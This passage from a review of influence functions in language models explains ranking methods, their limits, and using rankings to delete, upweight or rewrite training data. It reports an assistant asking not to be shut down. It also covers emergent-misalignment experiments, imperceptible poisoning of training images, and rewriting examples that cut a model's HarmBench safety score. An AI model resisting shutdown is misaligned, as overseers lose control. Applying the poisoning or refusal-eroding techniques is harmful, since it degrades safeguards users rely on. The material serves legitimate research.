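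A simpler explanation is that the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so two methods that rank everything in opposite orders would count as perfectly predictable. An accuracy of 75 per cent corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is still close to zero, the methods probably agree on some queries and rank documents in nearly reverse order on others. Anyone who wants to replace an influence function with plain gradient similarity should first check the sign of the correlation on a few queries.

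Even different ways of computing the same approximation can disagree. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three on 16 sentence pairs per phenomenon. K-FAC and EK-FAC gave almost identical rankings when they used the same compression, with correlations of at least 0.97. But when the software compressed each query's gradient to a low-rank matrix, which had made little difference for Grosse and colleagues, the correlation with the other versions was only 0.20 to 0.75. Precision at 10 was at most 6 points below the best version's, so the differences mattered little for finding relevant sentences, though they would matter more to someone who wants to know the rank of one particular document.

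The low agreement between families also suggests that a keyword filter discards many of the examples with the highest influence scores. Scoring a random sample of the discarded texts would show how many of them it discards.

### Why the verdicts differ

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* reaches the most negative conclusion. It tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. It gives three reasons: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian for such large models, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

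The MAGIC results suggest that the first two reasons matter more than the third. MAGIC's exact calculation predicted the effects of random deletions almost perfectly for a fine-tuned language model, so neither fine-tuning nor estimating effects from derivatives can be the whole problem. The third reason still applies to behaviour that no single text captures. An influence score estimates the change in loss on one exact answer. A model could become slightly less likely to give a particular refusal word for word and still refuse just as often.

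Another difficulty is that a fine-tuned model's prediction may come from pretraining data that was not scored. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 customer chats and then asks why it can name the capital of Poland. The source is in the pretraining data, but the software still ranks the 10,000 chats and puts one of them first. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this by choosing facts that the model could not state before fine-tuning. The two grammar studies trained their models from scratch and scored that training data, which therefore contained the sources, although Sindlinger and colleagues searched only a sample of 5 million sentences.

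The studies also used very different cutoffs. If the scores of irrelevant sentences vary randomly along a bell curve, the ten highest out of 5 million lie at least 4.6 standard deviations above the average, and a relevant sentence has to score about that high to enter the top ten. To be among the top 60,000 of 2.4 million, it only has to score about 2 standard deviations above the average. Dai and colleagues also averaged over hundreds of queries, which cancels much of the random variation, while the recovery test ranked sentences for one pair at a time. Influence scores can therefore be good at selecting a large group of sentences that matters and still be unreliable about which ten matter most.

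The tests differ most in whether they measure causal effect or topical relevance. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model's training data included its report of an event needs to find a document that describes the event, even if fifty others do too and deleting it would change nothing. BM25 is a sensible first choice for this, and a good recovery rate is evidence that a method would serve the newspaper well. A developer who wants the model to stop describing the event needs to find the documents whose removal has that effect, whatever they are about, which calls for a removal test with random deletions for comparison.

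## Reading and acting on a list of influential examples

A developer who wants to understand or change a model's behaviour has to read the training examples at the top of the list and decide what to do with them. Both steps easily go wrong because developers can mistake a high score for proof that an example caused the output.

### What the scores mean

Examples with positive scores supported the explained output and those with negative scores counted against it, but the two ends of a list often deal with the same subject. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their effect on a language model's tendency to decline questions that it can't answer reliably. Two examples from opposite ends of the ranking both involved questions that a model may be unable to answer. The positive one asked for the social security number of Alice from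 Wonderland, and the training answer declined to give one. The negative one asked whether two pieces of music were similar, and the training answer compared them.

A relevant example can score near zero because the model may learn the same thing from many other examples. Grosse and colleagues traced a 52-billion-parameter model's completion of the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*. The 100 most influential texts all contained nearly the same passage, yet the highest score was only 0.009, meaning that one more copy of that text would make the completion about 0.9 per cent more probable. The model clearly learned the sentence from texts that quote it, but so many do that no single copy has much effect.

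A ranking therefore does not identify the sole cause of an output or a text that the model copied. For eight other outputs of the same model, Grosse and colleagues found no text with a score above 1 and few above 0.1, which corresponds to a rise in probability of about 10.5 per cent. They concluded that many texts together had produced each output. They also looked for answers that copied a whole sentence or a paragraph's flow of ideas, and found no clear case apart from famous passages. This search could have found obvious copying, since the top texts contained the exact passage in all six tests with famous quotations.

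### Why the same examples head many lists

Unusual examples tend to have large gradients, and an example with a large gradient can rank high for many unrelated queries. Koh and Liang trained the top layer of an image classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. One photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its label a probability of only 77 per cent, compared with at least 90 per cent for every other image. The influence formula for logistic regression includes a factor of one minus this probability, which is 0.23 for this photograph and at most 0.10 for the others. The photograph could therefore rank near the top for many test images without closely resembling any of them.

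*Concept Influence* cites similar findings by other researchers. In vision models, highly influential images are often outliers rather than typical members of their class, and in language tasks the top examples often share many words with the query. Grosse and colleagues also noticed that texts whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often seemed unrelated to the query. To find these texts, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if one token carries all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 if three do. They marked texts above 2/3 as spurious and usually left them out of the examples they showed, though they don't know whether such texts reflect an error in the method or a real effect.

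Normalization reduces the advantage of large gradients. One way, which TrackStar uses, is to scale every gradient to a length of 1. RelatIF, which Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite proposed in 2020, instead divides each score by the size of the change that the example would cause in the parameters as a whole. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the two methods give the same ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters with a curvature of 1 each, and the query's gradient is (1, 0). Leaving out the factor 1/*n*, three training examples score as follows:

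| Training example | Gradient | Score | Score ÷ gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual record | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Typical record | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Record the model fits almost perfectly | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |

The unusual record ranks first in the raw list, although most of its gradient points in a direction that doesn't affect this query. Normalization moves the typical record above it, which gives a more sensible explanation. But normalization also gives the typical record the same score as a record whose deletion would have one-twentieth of the effect, so normalized scores are a poor guide to the effect of deletion. Normalization can also rank very short texts too high, as it did with fragments in the Wikipedia results of Sindlinger and colleagues.

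### What readers concluded about language models

Grosse and colleagues used such lists to study how language models generalize. They took answers from a fine-tuned assistant but computed the scores for pretrained models of different sizes, so the lists can't show what fine-tuning contributed.

The researchers most consistently observed that influential texts matched the query more abstractly in larger models. In one conversation, a user asked the assistant whether it should accept slightly harmful answers now in return for slightly unhelpful ones later, and the assistant warned of "a race to the bottom". For the model with 810 million parameters, an influential text was a comment about parody that contained the same phrase. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text discussed how to design safe objectives for AI systems. For simple facts, such as the usual measure of inflation,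 the top texts generally contained the answer at every model size. The texts plainly differ in the words they share with the response, but calling some matches "more abstract" is the researchers' interpretation.

Influence was concentrated, but still spread over many texts. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of 10 million texts, or 100,000 texts, accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this measure very crude because it ignores negative scores, and they suspect that it understates the concentration.

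The experiment on word order is more convincing, because the researchers wrote the training texts themselves and changed one thing at a time. The query stated an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Texts that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, even when the wording differed. Texts that gave the name first had much less, and removing the office from them made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The same happened with a query that translated English into Mandarin. One text scored 0.116 with the English first but 0.030 with the Mandarin first, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

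This does not prove that a model can't learn a fact from a sentence that states it in the reverse order. Grosse and colleagues point out that a full training run might connect the two orders in ways that the influence function does not detect.

They are also careful in interpreting the assistant's request not to be shut down. For the largest model, the most influential texts were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person, often with a wish to survive. They take this as only weak evidence for imitation over planning, because a general ability to plan could come from so many texts that none of them would rank high.

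Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with questions that require reasoning, such as arithmetic. For the reasoning questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer but often showed a procedure, such as a formula or a piece of code. Documents that influenced one question also tended to influence others of the same type. The model may have learned a general procedure from these documents, but confirming that would require retraining a model without them.

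### Tracing a trait instead of a text

An ordinary influence score explains one exact answer, so incidental words in that answer affect the ranking. *Concept Influence* replaces the answer's loss with a measure of a trait. When a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction **v** in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", for example by training a simple classifier on them. If *a*(*q*) stands for the activations on the query, the strength of the trait is *Q* = **v** · *a*(*q*). The earlier formula for a numerical output then gives the score, which is positive if the training example strengthened the trait. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, so users should check the sign in their software.)

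The main experiments studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four data sets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. They then ranked the examples, retrained on parts of the ranking, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the resulting models were.

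For Qwen and the "evil" trait, Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence scores at selecting data to remove on all four data sets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make the model more evil than training on everything. With the insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full data and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples. For sycophancy, however, a simpler method did best on two of the data sets.

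That method, Projection Difference, measures how much more strongly the trait appears in a training answer than in the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector Filter is simpler still and only measures the trait in the training text. Neither needs gradients, so both are much faster:

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
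| Ordinary influence score | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two figures also exclude the time needed to fit the curvature. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data, probably because a wrong sum does not resemble evil behaviour. Gradients helped most in such cases, where the harmful examples did not resemble the behaviour they caused.

Vector Filter did best on OASST1, a real collection of conversations with assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. A developer filtering ordinary data should probably try this method first.

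*Concept Influence* also grouped training examples by topic and scored each group's influence on one violent answer about revenge. Ordinary influence scores ranked legal terms and tax relief highest, while Concept Influence ranked slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. The paper reports that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times as high with Concept Influence, but that ratio means little because one score measures a change in loss and the other a change in activation.

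### Finding wrong labels

Influence scores can also help find errors in the training data, even without a particular prediction to explain. Koh and Liang rank each example by its influence on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the model would fit the example if it had not trained on it. For a logistic regression, this influence equals (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives to the example's label, multiplied by a factor that is larger for unusual features. Suppose one email's label has a probability of 0.1 and a factor of 0.01, while a second email's label has a probability of 0.5 and a factor of 0.2. The first email has the higher loss, 2.3 against 0.7, but the second has about six times the influence on itself. The second email's rare words let the model adapt to its label, so a wrong label is harder to find from the loss alone.

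Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter with 4,147 training emails. They flipped a random 10 per cent of the labels and simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects the wrong labels. Over 40 repeats, ordering the emails by influence repaired the data with fewer checks than ordering them by loss or at random. Bae and colleagues later had similar success with a neural network for handwritten digits.

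Both tests used random errors, which are probably easier to find than systematic ones. If a clerk mislabelled every loan of a certain type, removing one wrong record would hardly change the model's fit to that record, because the model would still learn the same error from the others. All of the wrong records would therefore have low scores.

An influential example can also be correct. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 20,000 records that included 24 children under ten. Three of these children had returned. After the researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not, the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, they computed influence scores for the correct answer, "will not return". The four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned counted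 against the correct answer, and the fourth supported it.

None of these four records was wrong. The training data had too few children, so the right response would be to add more records of children, not to delete the three with negative scores. This would have been harder to see from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting

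Luo and colleagues compared three ways of acting on the same list. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. For each model, they selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores for declining unanswerable questions, the 1,600 with the lowest, and random sets of the same size. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or replaced only their answers. Each time, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

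Deleting or upweighting influential examples did not consistently work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Using larger weights or more examples did not help.

Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after the researchers had replaced the selected answers with refusals:

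| Model | No change | Random examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the answers with compliant ones had the opposite effect on the models. The gains were largest for the kinds of question used to compute the scores. But among the questions that OLMo2-7B declined, the share that were actually unanswerable fell from 77 per cent to between 68 and 71 per cent.

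The results for refusing harmful requests show the same contrast. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, OLMo2-7B had a safety score of 84.1 per cent. Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered it to 81.6, and doubling the weight of those that supposedly opposed it raised it to 86.3. Deleting either group gave 82.5. Rewriting the supporting examples as compliant answers cut the score to 41.6, compared with 63.1 when random examples were rewritten the same way. Rewriting the supporting examples as refusals raised it only to 85.9, and the model's score on a test of unnecessary refusals fell from 51.6 to 25.2.

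Rewriting has an advantage over deletion because it gives the model 1,600 new examples to learn from. Deletion only removes old ones, and the model may still learn the same thing from the other 62,400 examples and the pretraining data. This also fits the earlier point that an example's score for deletion is a poor guide to the effect of changing its label. The comparison with random examples shows that influence scores were still useful for choosing which examples to change, even though they failed to predict the effects of changing weights.

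Deleting training examples can be useful, as the grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues showed. But their models had learned only from the corpus from which the researchers deleted examples. Luo and colleagues used models that had already been pretrained, and deleting fine-tuning examples cannot undo pretraining. Filtering also worked in the misalignment experiments, where half of the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful.

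The rankings partly carried over from one model to another. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5 per cent of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples and 49.5 per cent of the lowest, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Examples chosen with the smallest model generally worked better than random ones in the other three, which could save a lot of computation. But 12.5 to 15.2 per cent of Gemma's lowest-scoring examples were among the highest for the other models, so an example should be called "helpful" or "harmful" only in relation to a particular model.

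Even tiny changes to a training example's content can have large effects. Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter training images in their dog and fish data so slightly that a person could not see the difference. They separately attacked each of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. Altering one training image and retraining the top layer reversed the prediction for 57 per cent of them, and altering ten reversed all but one. Someone with an interest in the result can also manipulate the attribution itself, for example by submitting records designed to score highly when payment depends on the scores.

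### Whether the lists help people

Grosse and colleagues asked crowdworkers to summarize the most influential texts for seven queries and explain how they related to the query. The workers found most of the texts relevant, but this does not show that reading such lists helps people judge a model better. The spam experiment doesn't show this either, because it simulated the person checking the emails.

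Relevant examples could make people too confident. Someone who sees three similar loans that ended in default may accept a refusal without asking whether the model treated the applicant correctly. *Concept Influence* warns that people who look through top examples for a pattern can disagree, miss patterns or find the one they expected.

A proper test would give one group the most influential examples and another group examples that are just as similar to the input but chosen by a keyword search. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to new inputs, or decide which of its answers were wrong. The model should be wrong in half of the cases, as in Hase and Bansal's study of anchors, so that participants can't do well by trusting every answer.

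### Checklist for reporting a result

1. State the exact output and what a positive score means. If the output is a trait, say how the direction was found and in which layer.
2. Describe the data searched, including its size, any keyword filter, and whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning.
3. Name the method, software version, damping, layers and any normalization.
4. Show both ends of the list with their scores, next to some random examples. Report any texts left out as spurious.
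5. Check whether the same examples head the lists for unrelated queries.
6. Keep measurements apart from interpretation. "This text has a score of 0.1" is a measurement, while "the model learned this idea from the text" is an interpretation.
7. If the report recommends deleting, adding or rewriting data, test that action by retraining, and do the same to random examples for comparison. Report side effects as well as the intended change.
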